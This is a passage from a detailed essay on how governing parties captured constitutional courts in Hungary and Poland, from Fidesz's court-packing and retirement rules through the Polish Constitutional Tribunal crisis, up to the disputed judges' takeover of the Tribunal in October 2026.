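By April 2013 two more of the governing majority's choices had joined the Court, giving judges elected without the opposition a majority of eight to seven. In May the Court declined to review the content of the Fourth Amendment. In June the government offered to drop two of the most criticised rules, on moving cases between courts and on a special tax to pay for adverse judgments, and the Commission welcomed the offer. In December parliament abolished the age limit of 70 for constitutional judges. According to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026), this let five judges whom Fidesz preferred stay on, two years after parliament had decided that ordinary judges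 should retire at 62.

### How the new judges ruled

The three rights groups examined how eight judges elected by the governing parties alone had ruled. They chose 23 decisions from September 2011 to September 2014 on politically important subjects such as election law, the courts, the media and property. They counted a decision as serving the government's probable interests if the Court left the law standing, and as going against those interests if the Court annulled at least part of it.

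The court ruled for the government in none of the ten decisions before the new judges gained their majority, and in ten of the 13 afterwards. Six of the eight judges sided with the government in more than 80 percent of the cases. Stumpf did so in only about a third, and Péter Szalay in 57 percent.

The change from none of ten to ten of 13 is weaker evidence than it looks. The two sets of cases concerned different laws, and the Fourth Amendment changed the constitution at about the same time, so even an independent court might have annulled less. The sample is small, and the groups that chose the cases often opposed the government in court. Votes were secret, so the researchers assumed that a judge who published no dissent had agreed with the result.

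The dissents are more informative because they show how judges differed on the same case under the same constitution. When the Court ruled against the government, six of the eight judges published dissents siding with the government in at least two thirds of those cases. After April 2013 the dissents came from the other side, and András Bragyova and László Kiss, both elected under the old rules, dissented from all ten decisions that favoured the government.

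Szente, in *The Political Orientation of the Members*, found that judges voted fairly consistently with the party that had nominated them, whether left-liberal or conservative. This suggests that the old nomination rule had secured a mixture of partisans rather than neutral judges. Once one party could nominate alone, its judges no longer had to persuade anybody else.

### Retirement at 62

In Article 26 of the Fundamental Law, the governing majority lowered the mandatory retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to the general retirement age, then 62. Court presidents warned before the vote that this would end the careers of 274 judges, a tenth of the total, during 2012. They counted 228 who would already have turned 62 when the rule took effect, of whom 121 ran courts or supervised other judges. They also suspected that the government had put the rule in the constitution so that nobody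 could challenge it before the Constitutional Court.

The government said it wanted a uniform retirement age across the public service and more openings for young lawyers. The European Commission sued Hungary under the EU directive against discrimination at work, so the case concerned age, not judicial independence. On 6 November 2012, the Court of Justice accepted both aims as legitimate but found that lowering judges' retirement age did not serve them (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The radical lowering of the retirement age for Hungarian judges*, 2012).

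The judges who had to leave would lose at least 30 percent of their income, with no time to prepare, while Hungary was about to raise the general retirement age from 62 to 65. The change would also help young lawyers only briefly. Eight age groups would leave in 2012 and only one in 2013, and vacancies would then become even rarer as the general retirement age rose.

The Constitutional Court had already annulled the statutory rules on 16 July 2012. It held that parliament could lower the retirement age only gradually, and by a cardinal act. Seven judges dissented, including all six sitting judges whom the rights groups later studied. But the first and largest group of judges affected by the rules had retired on 30 June.

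After the EU judgment, the Government of Hungary noted in *EU court rules Hungary retirement law for judges discriminatory* that the law was no longer in force and declined to comment further. But the annulment had not restored the retired judges to their posts. They had to wait until April 2013, when a new law let them choose a year's salary as compensation, a paid reserve post, or a return to ordinary judicial work with back pay. Former court presidents and heads of division could return to those positions only if nobody had filled them.

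Tünde Handó, whom parliament had elected in December 2011 to run the new National Judicial Office, had most of the power to fill the vacant posts. She was married to József Szájer, a Fidesz politician who had helped draft the Fundamental Law. The new law lowered the retirement age to 65, in steps to 2023. So although the government lost in two courts, it still got earlier retirement and new people in many senior posts.

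### András Baka

The Hungarian parliament elected András Baka president of the Supreme Court in 2009, after he had served for 17 years as a judge at the European Court of Human Rights. His six-year term was due to end in June 2015. He also chaired the National Council of Justice, and the law required him in that role to give an opinion on bills that affected the courts.

He criticised the retirement rule and a law annulling convictions from the 2006 riots. In August 2011 he became the first Supreme Court president to challenge a law before the Constitutional Court, and won. On 3 November he told parliament that the planned National Judicial Office would give its president unconstitutional powers that nobody could check.

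Until then the governing side had said that his position was safe. Fidesz member Gergely Gulyás said on the radio in April 2011 that only the court's name would change, to Kúria, its historical Hungarian name. A state secretary at the justice ministry repeated the assurance in October. But on 19 November, sixteen days after Baka's speech, Gulyás introduced a bill requiring parliament to elect a Kúria president by the end of the year. Other members proposed ending Baka's mandate, and it ended on 1 January 2012, three and a half years early.

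He could not apply for the new post either. The courts bill now required five years' experience as a judge in Hungary, as the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights notes, and most of his had been in Strasbourg. Parliament later changed the law to count service on the Constitutional Court, and in 2020 it elected András Zs. Varga, a constitutional judge who had never sat on an ordinary court, to head the Kúria.

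Baka's vice-president, who lost his post in the same way, complained to the Constitutional Court. In March 2013 it rejected his complaint by eight votes to seven, finding that the reorganisation of the courts and the Kúria's wider tasks justified his removal. Baka instead took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, whose Grand Chamber ruled on 23 June 2016 that Hungary had violated his right of access to a court and his freedom of expression (Cannoot 2016, *Baka v. Hungary*).

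The government had ended Baka's term through constitutional provisions, which, as the Human Rights House Foundation points out, no Hungarian court could review. The judges found that it did so because of his public criticism. According to the International Commission of Jurists' *European Court*, they held that he had a duty as well as a right to comment on the reforms.

Baka received 70,000 euros in damages and 30,000 for legal costs, according to XpatLoop's *ECTHR Upholds Ruling Against Hungary In Former Top Judge’s Case* (2016). The judgment came a year and a day after his term as president would have ended, so he had no remaining term to return to.

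### Elections, audits and prosecutions

In 2010 the new parliament ended the terms of the election commission's members and chose their replacements. From 2013 a two-thirds majority of parliament elected the commission's seven permanent members for nine years. Parliamentary parties could also send delegates, so the opposition could see and contest the commission's decisions but not outvote the permanent members.

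The election commission's handling of a referendum proposal in 2016 drew wide criticism. A group of shaven-headed men blocked a Socialist politician at the election office while someone else handed in a rival question on Sunday shopping. The commission accepted the rival question, but the Kúria reversed the decision, which showed that the courts could still correct the commission.

The State Audit Office checks public spending and the finances of political parties. In July 2010 parliament elected László Domokos, until then a Fidesz member of parliament, to head it for 12 years. In December 2017, four months before an election, the office found that Jobbik, by then one of Fidesz's main rivals, had rented billboards below the market price. By law a party that accepts a forbidden donation pays the amount to the state and loses the same sum from its subsidy, so the finding cost Jobbik about 660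 million forints, roughly two million euros. The party could not appeal to a court. Smaller opposition parties received penalties soon afterwards.

The office defended the penalty as an ordinary application of the law, and selling billboard space cheaply can be a hidden donation. But it did not treat the government's own billboards as support for Fidesz, though they were paid for with public money and carried much the same messages as the party's campaign. The office was not always lenient towards the government's allies. In 2025, under Domokos's successor, it reported huge losses at a foundation of the central bank and filed a criminal complaint. An Orbán ally had led the bank until that year.

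The head of the audit office also sits on the three-member Budget Council, which can veto the state budget. If parliament has no budget by the end of March, the president may dissolve it. Bánkuti and Scheppele warned in *Hungary's Illiberal Turn* that Fidesz was placing loyalists in long-term posts from which they could obstruct later governments, and these powers are a practical means of doing so.

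Péter Polt, a former Fidesz member, returned as prosecutor general in December 2010 for a nine-year term, and parliament re-elected him in 2019. Electing a successor required a two-thirds vote in parliament, and he stayed in office until one was elected, so a third of parliament could keep him there indefinitely.

Critics blamed Polt for cases that ended without charges. In the best-known case, EU investigators found serious irregularities in street-lighting contracts won by a company once part-owned by Orbán's son-in-law, but Hungarian police closed the case in 2018. Prosecutors did charge a Fidesz member of parliament in 2019 and a former deputy justice minister in 2022, so the governing party was not completely immune.

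### With and without two thirds, 2014 to 2026

Fidesz won its second two-thirds majority in 2014, with about 45 percent of the list vote and 133 of 199 seats, the minimum required. A new election law counted each district winner's surplus votes toward their party's national list, which gave Fidesz about six more seats. The Constitutional Court upheld the rule, with Bragyova and Kiss among the dissenters. The ruling was at most the weak form of abusive judicial review.

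Fidesz lost its two-thirds majority in a by-election in February 2015, and for the next three years it had to bargain with other parties for votes that required one. In November 2016 it needed the help of the opposition party LMP to fill four vacant seats on the Constitutional Court. That same month, a constitutional amendment against resettling migrants under EU quotas failed by two votes.

Weeks later the Court ruled that it could review EU measures that threatened Hungary's "constitutional identity". This gave the government much of what the amendment would have done, and it no longer needed a two-thirds majority to get it. The ombudsman had asked for the ruling a year earlier, so the judges did not take up the question simply to make up for the failed amendment.

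Fidesz regained its two-thirds majority in 2018 and kept it in 2022. In the April 2026 election, Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Orbán and won a two-thirds majority. Two men elected by the Fidesz majority still held important posts. Tamás Sulyok, who had become a constitutional judge in 2014, was president of the republic, and Polt had moved from the prosecution service to head the Constitutional Court in 2025. Magyar asked both to resign and, when they refused, proposed the Seventeenth Amendment to end their terms.

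## Poland: disputed seats and disabling statutes, 2015 to 2023

Law and Justice, the nationalist conservative party of Jarosław Kaczyński, won Poland's parliamentary election in October 2015 with 235 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, the lower house. That was enough to pass ordinary laws but not to amend the constitution, which takes a two-thirds vote. Fidesz had a two-thirds majority in Hungary, while Law and Justice relied on partners to keep even an ordinary one, as Szwed (2025) notes in *Choice Illusions*. Law and Justice still took over the Constitutional Tribunal by using statutes and a president from its own side, and by refusing to obey rulings.

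Article 194 of the constitution protects the Tribunal's seats by fixing the number of judges at fifteen and having the Sejm elect each one individually for a single nine-year term. But the Sejm needs only an absolute majority to elect a judge, and Article 197 leaves the Tribunal's organisation and procedure to ordinary statute.

### Five judges for three vacancies

Five Constitutional Tribunal judges' terms were due to end in late 2015, three on 6 November and the others on 2 and 8 December. Civic Platform, the liberal party that had governed since 2007, lost the presidency in May to Law and Justice's candidate, Andrzej Duda, and faced a parliamentary election in the autumn. In June its majority passed a new statute on the Tribunal. A working group that included judges had prepared the bill and agreed that neutral bodies, such as universities and the bar, should be able to propose candidates.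 According to the Venice Commission's *Opinion on Amendments to the Act of 25 June 2015* (2016), parliament removed that proposal. Parliament also added a transitional clause, Article 137, which let the outgoing Sejm choose successors for every judge whose term ended in 2015.

On 8 October, at its last session, the old Sejm elected five judges. The new Sejm first met on 12 November. Only three of the seats had fallen vacant by then, so the old majority had filled two that the new Sejm was entitled to fill.

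Those two seats would not have changed who controlled the Tribunal, since the old majority had already chosen most of the other judges. But by Law and Justice's count, filling them would have brought that majority's appointees to 14 of 15. The new government had a real grievance over the two seats, and used it to justify refilling all five.

### The oath and the replacement judges

By statute, constitutional judges take their oath before the president. Duda did not swear in any of the five, citing doubts about their election. Law and Justice deputies had challenged Article 137 at the Tribunal on 23 October, but they withdrew the case on 10 November, after their party had won the election. A week later, Civic Platform deputies filed the same application against their own party's law, which kept the question before the Tribunal.

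On 19 November the new majority passed an amendment that reopened nominations for all five seats and made a judge's term begin with the oath. On 25 November it resolved, without citing a legal basis, that the October elections of judges had no legal effect. On 30 November the Tribunal told the Sejm not to elect any judges before the Tribunal's ruling. The Sejm elected five other judges on 2 December, and Duda swore in four of them at 1:30 the next morning, hours before the ruling.

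Five judges issued the judgment of 3 December, because the Tribunal's president, Andrzej Rzepliński, and two colleagues had helped to draft the June statute and stepped aside. The five judges held that the Sejm in office on the day a seat falls vacant must fill it. Otherwise, they reasoned, a majority could elect judges to seats that would fall vacant years later. They also held that Poland's president must take the oath from an elected judge immediately and cannot refuse.

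| Seats | Previous term ended | Elected in October | Elected in December | Result of the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 6 November, under the old Sejm | Never sworn in | Sworn in overnight on 2–3 December | October election valid, so the seats were already full |
| Two | 2 and 8 December, under the new Sejm | Never sworn in | Sworn in on 3 and 9 December | The new Sejm had the right to fill them |

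On 9 December the Tribunal annulled the new nomination rule as it applied to the first three seats, noting that seating both sets of judges would make a court of eighteen. It also annulled the rule that a term begins with the oath. In January 2016 Rzepliński seated the two judges whose December election was valid, Julia Przyłębska and Piotr Pszczółkowski. The Tribunal then had twelve sitting judges. Duda still refused to swear in three elected judges, and Rzepliński refused to seat three who had been sworn in.

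A president who refuses to swear in judges can in effect veto their appointment. The Polish constitution requires an oath from deputies and ministers but does not mention one for constitutional judges, so the Venice Commission saw the president's role as mainly ceremonial. It compared the dispute with *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 US Supreme Court case about a new administration that withheld commissions from officials the previous president had appointed. The Court held that the appointments were already complete.

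### A statute that would have paralysed the Tribunal

The government could still expect to lose cases, since even five judges are a minority on a bench of fifteen. On 22 December 2015 the Sejm passed a statute changing the Tribunal's procedure. It took effect on 28 December, the day Duda signed it. Three of its rules mattered most.

A full bench now had to hear any challenge to a law brought by a state body, and a full bench needed 13 judges instead of nine. The Tribunal had 12, so it could review such laws only if Duda swore in one of the October judges or Rzepliński seated one of the three disputed December judges.

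The new rule required a full bench to reach a two-thirds majority to annul a law, where a simple majority had previously been enough. A bench of 13 judges would now need nine votes, and a bench of 15 would need ten. If the five December judges voted together to uphold a law, a bench of 15 could annul it only if the other ten all agreed, and a bench of 13 could not annul it at all. The rule did not apply to complaints by individuals, which panels of seven decided by simple majority, so a law could survive a challenge from the ombudsman and then be annulled by four votes to three on a citizen's complaint. Under the constitution, the Tribunal rules "by a majority of votes", which Polish constitutional lawyers had read as a simple majority.

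The Tribunal would have to schedule hearings on challenges from state bodies in the order they arrived. Cases that ended in a judgment took 21 months on average, so the government could apply a new law long before the Tribunal ruled on it. Full-bench hearings also required six months' notice, with few exceptions. If the Tribunal referred a question to the EU's Court of Justice, as it had in July 2015, the rule, read strictly, would hold up every later case until the answer came.

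The government said that hearing cases in the order they arrived would protect the right to a trial within a reasonable time. The Venice Commission found no backlog that justified the rule, since only four cases from 2012 and 2013 were still pending. The government also cited foreign courts that require a two-thirds majority, but most of them do so only for special matters such as banning a political party. The Czech court was a closer match because nine of its fifteen judges must agree to annul a statute, but the Czech constitution has no clause like Poland's on majority voting.

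Other provisions let the president and the justice minister start disciplinary proceedings against a judge and gave the Sejm the final decision on dismissal. In January 2016 the Sejm also cut the Tribunal's budget by about a tenth. Within three months of taking office, the majority had acted on all five control points.

The Tribunal now had to review a statute that, if it applied, prevented it from sitting. It decided to judge the statute directly against the constitution, without applying the statute's quorum and voting rules. Przyłębska and Pszczółkowski, two of the twelve judges listed in the judgment (Polish Constitutional Tribunal, 2016), dissented, arguing that the statute was already in force. The judgment, issued on 9 March, struck down the whole statute because of how parliament had passed it. It also struck down several of the statute's rules because they made the Tribunal's work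 impossible.

Judges exempting themselves from a law on their own procedure is uncomfortable, but the alternative is worse. The Venice Commission pointed out that parliament could otherwise abolish constitutional review with one sentence that took effect at once, and no court could ever examine that change.

### Rulings missing from the official journal

Under Article 190 of the constitution, the Tribunal's judgments are final and the state must publish them immediately. They take effect on publication. The government had already delayed the two December rulings by up to two weeks while the prime minister's office questioned the size of the bench. It refused to publish the judgment of 9 March.

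Refusing to publish a ruling requires no vote in parliament. The prime minister's office leaves the ruling out of the official journal, which gives officials a formal reason to keep applying the annulled law. The government justified its refusal by saying that the Tribunal had ignored the new quorum and voting rules, but this was circular because the Tribunal had just annulled those rules. If the argument were sound, any government could protect a statute by writing into it conditions that the reviewing court cannot meet. The Council of Europe reported the Venice Commission's warning that this unprecedented refusal would deepen the crisis.

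In July 2016 the Sejm passed a new statute on the Tribunal, which required Rzepliński to give cases to every judge whom the president had sworn in. The Tribunal annulled that requirement on 11 August, and the prime minister refused to publish that ruling too. Both judgments appeared in the journal only on 5 June 2018, with a note that the Tribunal had issued them in breach of the law and that the statutes they concerned were no longer in force.

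The government weakened the Tribunal by refusing to publish rulings, but did not capture it. The Tribunal continued to hear cases throughout 2016, and Rzepliński still kept the three disputed judges from hearing them.

### A new president of the Tribunal

Rzepliński's term ended on 19 December 2016. In the three weeks before, the Sejm had passed three more statutes, one of which created the post of acting president of the Tribunal. The acting president had to assign cases to all judges who had taken the oath before the president of the republic, and those judges had to attend the meeting that proposed candidates for permanent president. Duda had sworn in only some of the judges the Sejm elected, so under this statute his choices decided who counted as a judge.

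On 20 December Duda appointed Przyłębska acting president, and she admitted the three disputed judges that day. She became permanent president the next day. The three October judges never sat.

The head of the Tribunal chooses which judges hear a case. The rules required her to assign judges alphabetically but also to consider the type of case, the number pending and the order in which they arrived, which left her room to choose. For example, in October 2017 a panel of five ruled on the ombudsman's challenge to the statute that had let the three judges in. Two of them, Mariusz Muszyński and Henryk Cioch, sat on the panel, with Muszyński presiding. It upheld the statute by four votes to one.

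The ombudsman asked the Tribunal in 16 cases to exclude the disputed judges, and those judges helped decide the requests. He eventually withdrew several challenges to important laws. For the government, this was better than winning the cases, because no hearing could expose the laws' defects.

### What the captured court did

Several rulings solved problems for the government. In July 2018 the Tribunal held that Duda had been entitled to pardon Mariusz Kamiński, a Law and Justice politician, before a final judgment in his case. The prosecutor general, who was also the justice minister, had requested the ruling. In March 2019 the Tribunal upheld the new rules for electing the National Council of the Judiciary, which proposes candidates for judgeships, at the new council's request. Wolne Sądy's *How the CT is used to solve the PiS government's problems* sets out both cases. Wolne Sądy is a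 campaign group and picked examples that support its argument. But supporters of a law seldom need a court to approve it unless other judges have started to doubt it, so the requests from the council and the prosecutor general suggest that such doubts existed.

The ruling with the widest effect on Polish life came on 22 October 2020. At the request of a group made up mainly of Law and Justice deputies, the Tribunal annulled the provision that allowed abortion when the foetus had a severe and irreversible defect or an incurable, life-threatening illness. More than nine in ten legal abortions in Poland had been carried out on that ground. The Sejm had voted down a much stricter bill in 2016 after mass protests, and the ruling spared the party another vote on the subject. It also led to huge protests. The government now used its control over publication to delay a judgment it favoured, keeping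 the ruling out of the official journal, and so out of force, until 27 January 2021.

The abortion ruling was not abusive judicial review by Landau and Dixon's definition, because it did not attack elections or the checks on government. The ruling of 7 October 2021 on EU law comes closer to meeting that definition. The EU's Court of Justice had relied on Article 19 of the EU treaty, which obliges member states to provide effective courts, to review Law and Justice's changes to the Polish judiciary. At the prime minister's request, the Tribunal held that using Article 19 in this way was unconstitutional. Other European constitutional courts have also claimed final authority over EU law, but this ruling protected measures that had weakened the independence of Poland's courts, and it came from a court whose own independence was in dispute. The European Commission sued Poland over the ruling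 and won in December 2025.

### Xero Flor v. Poland

The legal status of the disputed judges reached the European Court of Human Rights through a compensation claim by Xero Flor, a company that grows turf. Boar and deer damaged its turf in 2010 and 2011. The state forests agency paid only part of the loss, because a ministerial regulation reduced compensation according to the time of year, to a quarter of the assessed value for damage before mid-April. The company argued that only a statute could limit property rights, and after losing in the ordinary courts it turned to the Constitutional Tribunal. On 5 July 2017 a panel of five voted three to two to end the case without ruling on the merits. Muszyński was the judge rapporteur, who prepares the case for the others. Duda appointed him vice-president of the Tribunal on the same day.

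In the European Court of Human Rights' *Xero Flor w Polsce sp. z o.o. v. Poland* (2021), seven judges unanimously found that the company had not had a hearing before a "tribunal established by law". They applied a three-step test from an Icelandic case decided five months earlier:

1. There was a manifest breach of domestic law. The Sejm had elected Muszyński to a seat that was already full, and Duda had refused the oath to the judge entitled to it.
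2. The breach concerned a fundamental rule of appointment, not a technicality, and the authorities had persisted in it against several binding judgments.
3. Polish law gave the company no way to contest the appointment.

The Polish government answered that the Tribunal had reviewed only statutes and had never ruled on an individual judge's election. It also said that no Polish body had the power to overturn an election by the Sejm. The Strasbourg judges replied that the government had not explained how, if so, the new Sejm and the president had been able to overturn the October 2015 elections of judges. They gave little if any weight to the October 2017 ruling, because two judges on its panel had been deciding on their own status.

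Judge Krzysztof Wojtyczek agreed that Poland had violated the company's rights. He criticised the procedure, however, because the statement of facts the court sent to both sides had left out the events of 2015, which made it harder for them to argue the point.

The Strasbourg court awarded Xero Flor 3,418 euros for its costs but no compensation for its turf, because it could not say how a properly composed panel would have decided the case. Its judgment also could not remove Muszyński from the bench. The court had relied on the European Convention's fair-trial guarantee to find fault with the Tribunal's composition. In November 2021, at the prosecutor general's request, the Tribunal declared that guarantee unconstitutional in so far as it covered the Tribunal or let the Strasbourg court review the election of the Tribunal's judges.

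### Fewer cases and fewer rulings

Before the crisis the Tribunal received some 500 to 600 cases a year. The number fell to 360 in 2016 and 282 in 2017, according to ruleoflaw.pl's *From Constitutional to Political Justice*. The Tribunal's reports show a fall from 623 cases in 2015 to 213 in 2020. The number of judgments also fell, from 119 in 2014 and 173 in 2015 to 99 in 2016 and 89 in 2017. In 2018 the Tribunal issued only 65 decisions, 29 of them orders rather than judgments.

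The decline began in Rzepliński's last year, when the government was obstructing the Tribunal from outside, so the new leadership can't explain all of it. A more telling figure is the number of questions that other Polish courts refer to the Tribunal when they doubt that a law they must apply is constitutional. ruleoflaw.pl's *The Constitutional Tribunal has gone on holiday* reports 135 referrals in the record year of 2015, 15 in 2018 and 23 in 2019. Nine of the 23 came from the Supreme Court, which had referred none the year before, and the article attributes these to the court's newly appointed judges.

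Some of the fall may reflect doubt that a panel with a disputed judge could give a valid answer, rather than fear of an unfavourable one. In either case, judges were taking fewer of their doubts about laws to the body meant to settle them. Public confidence in the Tribunal dropped from 37 percent in 2016 to 22 percent in 2022, in surveys by the Polish pollster CBOS. The Tribunal also became harder for outsiders to study. It rejected every request for public information that the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights (2021) made for its report.

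### Law and Justice's own case

Law and Justice's defence starts with Civic Platform's conduct in 2015. *The War over the Constitutional Tribunal*, by Kida and Marcin Romanowski, sets out that defence at length. It is a polemic, and Romanowski was a deputy justice minister in the Law and Justice government, but it contains serious arguments.

Defenders of Law and Justice say that Civic Platform packed the Tribunal first. The judges whose terms were ending dated from 2006, when conservatives briefly governed. After losing the presidency, the liberals wrote Article 137 so they could take all five seats before voters could remove them. The Tribunal agreed that filling the two seats due to open in December was unconstitutional, and the Venice Commission traced the whole conflict to the old Sejm's actions. Kosař and Šipulová also list filling a seat before it is due as a packing technique.

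The defence is weaker on the other three seats. Kida and Romanowski rely on the principle of discontinuity, under which business that one parliament leaves unfinished lapses when the next one meets. On this view, the October elections were incomplete without an oath, so the new Sejm had to start again. But the judges had not taken the oath only because Duda had refused to swear them in. If that made their elections lapse, a president could cancel any appointment by refusing the oath until the next parliament met. The Tribunal had held that a judge's election is complete when the Sejm votes.

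They also correctly point out that Duda could have convened the new Sejm as early as 26 October, in which case all five seats would have fallen vacant during its term. He chose 12 November instead.

Another argument was that the Tribunal was already partisan and needed more pluralism. Officials showed charts of the judges, coloured by party, to the Venice Commission's delegation. The concern was partly reasonable, since one side had won two elections in a row and filled most of the bench. Poland's rule that an absolute majority elects the Tribunal's judges made this likely, and the Commission recommended a supermajority with a way to break deadlocks. But three sitting judges had been elected with votes from the opposition of the time. The Commission also rejected the idea that a judge represents the party that elected him, and said that constitutional judges have a "duty of ingratitude" towards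 those who chose them.

Even if a proportionate response to earlier packing can be legitimate, Law and Justice's response went well beyond the wrong it complained of. Remedying Civic Platform's breach required two seats, and Law and Justice had both by 12 January 2016. It also claimed the other three and passed statutes that would have stopped the Tribunal from working.

Law and Justice won the most votes again in October 2023 but could not form a government. By then its majorities in the Sejm had elected all fifteen judges.

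## How new governments in Poland and Hungary tried to recover the courts

Voters removed Law and Justice from government in October 2023 and Fidesz in April 2026, but the constitutional judges both parties had chosen stayed in office. Donald Tusk, a liberal, became Poland's prime minister in December 2023 with a coalition that held 248 of the Sejm's 460 seats. He needed 276 to override a presidential veto and 307 to amend the constitution. President Andrzej Duda opposed the government until he left office in August 2025, and so did his successor, Karol Nawrocki. In Hungary, Péter Magyar's Tisza party won enough seats to rewrite the constitution on its own, as Fidesz had done.

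### Poland: ignoring the Tribunal

Tusk's government did not accept the Constitutional Tribunal as legitimate because disputed judges still sat on it. The government effectively ignored the Tribunal's rulings, according to Notes from Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court announces 12-month suspension of chief justice* (2026). Bogdan Święczkowski, the Tribunal's president, counted more than 70 rulings that the government had refused to carry out by May 2026 (Notes from Poland, 2026).

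The *Xero Flor* judgment supported the government's position on rulings by panels that included a disputed judge. But the government kept rulings out of the official journal, as Law and Justice had done in 2016. *The Rule of Law à la Carte*, a polemic by Kwaśniewski, the head of the conservative legal institute Ordo Iuris, reports that some Polish courts applied the unpublished rulings, reasoning that they bind from the moment the Tribunal announces them, and others did not. A person's rights could therefore depend on which judge heard the case. Kwaśniewski adds that coalition members moved to cut the Tribunal's 2024 budget, and that the chairman of the Sejm's finance committee openly said the aim was to stop the judges' pay.

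In September 2024 Tusk said that Poland needed "militant democracy", and that some lawyers would probably think some of his government's actions did not fully comply with the law.

The government also drafted two statutes and a constitutional amendment that would have ended the terms of all sitting constitutional judges. In December 2024 the Venice Commission found that this would breach the principle that judges are irremovable, according to wPolityce's *Komisja Wenecka przeciwko wygaszeniu kadencji sędziów TK*. But it accepted that Poland could remove judges who had taken seats that were already full. The Commission also told the government to publish the missing rulings, with notes on their legal status where necessary, according to ČT24's *Polská ústavní krize. Jak reagovaly evropské instituce?*

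The amendment could not pass without Law and Justice's votes. Parliament passed the two statutes in 2024, but instead of signing them Duda sent them to the Tribunal for review, which let the judges the reform was meant to constrain decide whether it became law.

In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Tribunal had broken EU law in two 2021 rulings that rejected the authority of the European courts. It also held that the Tribunal was not an independent and impartial court because of the irregular appointments of 2015 and Julia Przyłębska's selection as president in 2016. Poland could not use its "constitutional identity" to avoid shared values such as judicial independence, according to Diena.lt's *ESTT*. The judgment strengthened Tusk's case against the Tribunal, but the Court of Justice could not remove a Polish judge or fill a seat.

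### Eight new judges and three oaths

The coalition had meanwhile left seats on the Tribunal empty as judges' terms ended. Nawrocki's chief of staff, Zbigniew Bogucki, accused the coalition of doing this for a year and three months to paralyse the Tribunal (300Polityka, *Bogucki*, 2026). The accusation has some merit, given the Tribunal's December 2015 ruling on the Sejm's duty to fill vacancies.

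In 2026 the coalition changed course. On 13 March the Sejm elected six judges at once, and it chose two more later in the year. Each judge then had to swear the oath before the president.

| Elected | Judges | Oath in Nawrocki's presence | Oath without him |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Magdalena Bentkowska, Dariusz Szostek | 1 April | – |
| March 2026 | Marcin Dziurda, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, Krystian Markiewicz, Maciej Taborowski | No | 9 April |
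| June 2026 | Sławomir Patyra | Yes | – |
| September 2026 | Maciej Berek | No | October |

The four judges whom Nawrocki did not invite in April had twice asked him to set a date for their oath, according to XYZ's *Dispute over the Constitutional Tribunal* (2026). When he did not reply, they took the oath in the Sejm building in front of the Speaker and a notary, and sent Nawrocki their signed oaths. Święczkowski turned them away when they came to the Tribunal to start work.

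### What "before the president" means

The statute, which Law and Justice passed in 2016, requires constitutional judges to take an oath *wobec* the president. The Polish preposition can mean "in the presence of" or "towards". Bogucki insisted on the first meaning. The justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, argued that the word no longer had to mean face to face, and that the president had no power to choose who became a constitutional judge (Brussels Signal's *Tusk government prepares to defy Polish president and move in judges* (2026)).

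Nawrocki's office went further and treated the ceremony in parliament as a refusal to take the oath before the president. Under the same statute, a judge who refuses that oath resigns the seat. But these judges had asked to swear before him, and he had not given them a date.

The president's side also objected to the election itself. Kwaśniewski lists two irregularities: the Speaker shortened the seven-day wait between nominations and the vote without a formal resolution, and the Sejm's rapporteur did not mention that a committee had approved one of the opposition's candidates, Michał Skwarzyński, who then lost by 253 votes to 172. Even Ordo Iuris could not conclude that the election was void, and argued only that the doubts justified a delay.

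Any flaw in the procedure would have affected all six judges, but Nawrocki swore in two of them. According to Kwaśniewski, he did so because two seats had fallen vacant since he took office, and because two more judges would bring the Tribunal to the 11 it needs for a full bench. Neither reason concerns the legality of the vote. They imply that the president can allocate the seats, a power that the constitution gives to the Sejm.

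Early in May the European Court of Human Rights issued an interim measure, a temporary order while it considers a case, requiring Poland to let the four judges work. The Tribunal replied that the Strasbourg court had no authority in the matter. On 12 May, at the request of Law and Justice deputies, a five-judge panel of the Tribunal ruled, with two judges dissenting, that the president has no duty to administer the oath and that a judge must take it in his physical presence. The ruling contradicted the Tribunal's own judgment of December 2015. Żurek dismissed it because disputed judges had taken part.

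Parliamentarians at the Council of Europe then asked the Venice Commission for an opinion. In the opinion, adopted on 9 October, the Commission again treated the president's part in the oath as ceremonial. It recommended that he receive the judges' oath promptly, without reviewing their election by the Sejm, according to TVN24's *Jest opinia Komisji Weneckiej w sprawie ślubowania sędziów Trybunału Konstytucyjnego* (2026). If he refused or delayed, the Commission said, Poland should let judges swear the oath without him, provided that they used the prescribed form, had the oath properly verified and sent it to him.

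That is close to what the four had done in April, though recommending that Poland allow such an oath is not quite the same as finding the April ceremony valid. The Commission found no single European model for such oaths (Rzeczpospolita's *Komisja Wenecka uderza w Nawrockiego. Jednoznaczne stanowisko ws. sędziów TK*). In *Skandaliczne! Komisja Wenecka próbuje ograniczyć*, the conservative outlet Fronda answered that an advisory body cannot set aside a statute in force, under which a judge's service begins only with the oath. Nawrocki's adviser Dariusz Dudek maintained that the president had never formally refused any oath (UA.News' *Venice Commission adopts opinion on judges’ oaths in Poland*). However, an indefinite delay has the same effect as a refusal and is harder to challenge.

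The president had also asked the Tribunal to settle his dispute with the Sejm over their powers. His spokesman said that he would do nothing about the four oaths until it ruled, according to RMF24's *Jest opinia Komisji Weneckiej w sprawie TK. Rzecznik prezydenta odpowiada*. Such disputes need a full bench of 11. By the autumn the Tribunal had at most ten judges, counting the three new ones Święczkowski had admitted, so it could not rule until somebody admitted another.

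The objection to Berek was more serious. Opposition deputies doubted that he had the ten years of legal practice the law requires, and Nawrocki's office asked for documents to prove it. Berek had also been a minister in Tusk's government. The Justice Ministry's own reform proposals, which the Venice Commission examined in 2024, would have barred people from the Tribunal for four years after leaving a government post.

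### The takeover of 30 October

On 30 October the eight judges took control of the Tribunal. Korwin-Piotrowska announced that she was now running it as the judge with the longest service, which evidently counts a judge's whole career, since she had joined the Tribunal only that year. She ordered Święczkowski and his deputy, Bartłomiej Sochański, to stop work for a month. Police surrounded the building. Nawrocki came in person that night, and there was a scuffle with judges at the entrance. Święczkowski called the takeover a coup.

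Korwin-Piotrowska relied on Article 130 of the law on ordinary courts, which allows the justice minister or the head of a court to take a judge off duty for up to 30 days, until a disciplinary court decides the case. The law does not say who may do this to the head of the Constitutional Tribunal. She reasoned that he could not act against himself, and that the power to act against him could not depend on his permission, so it had to pass to the longest-serving judge. She also invoked "higher constitutional necessity", since Święczkowski and Nawrocki had left the Tribunal unable to function.

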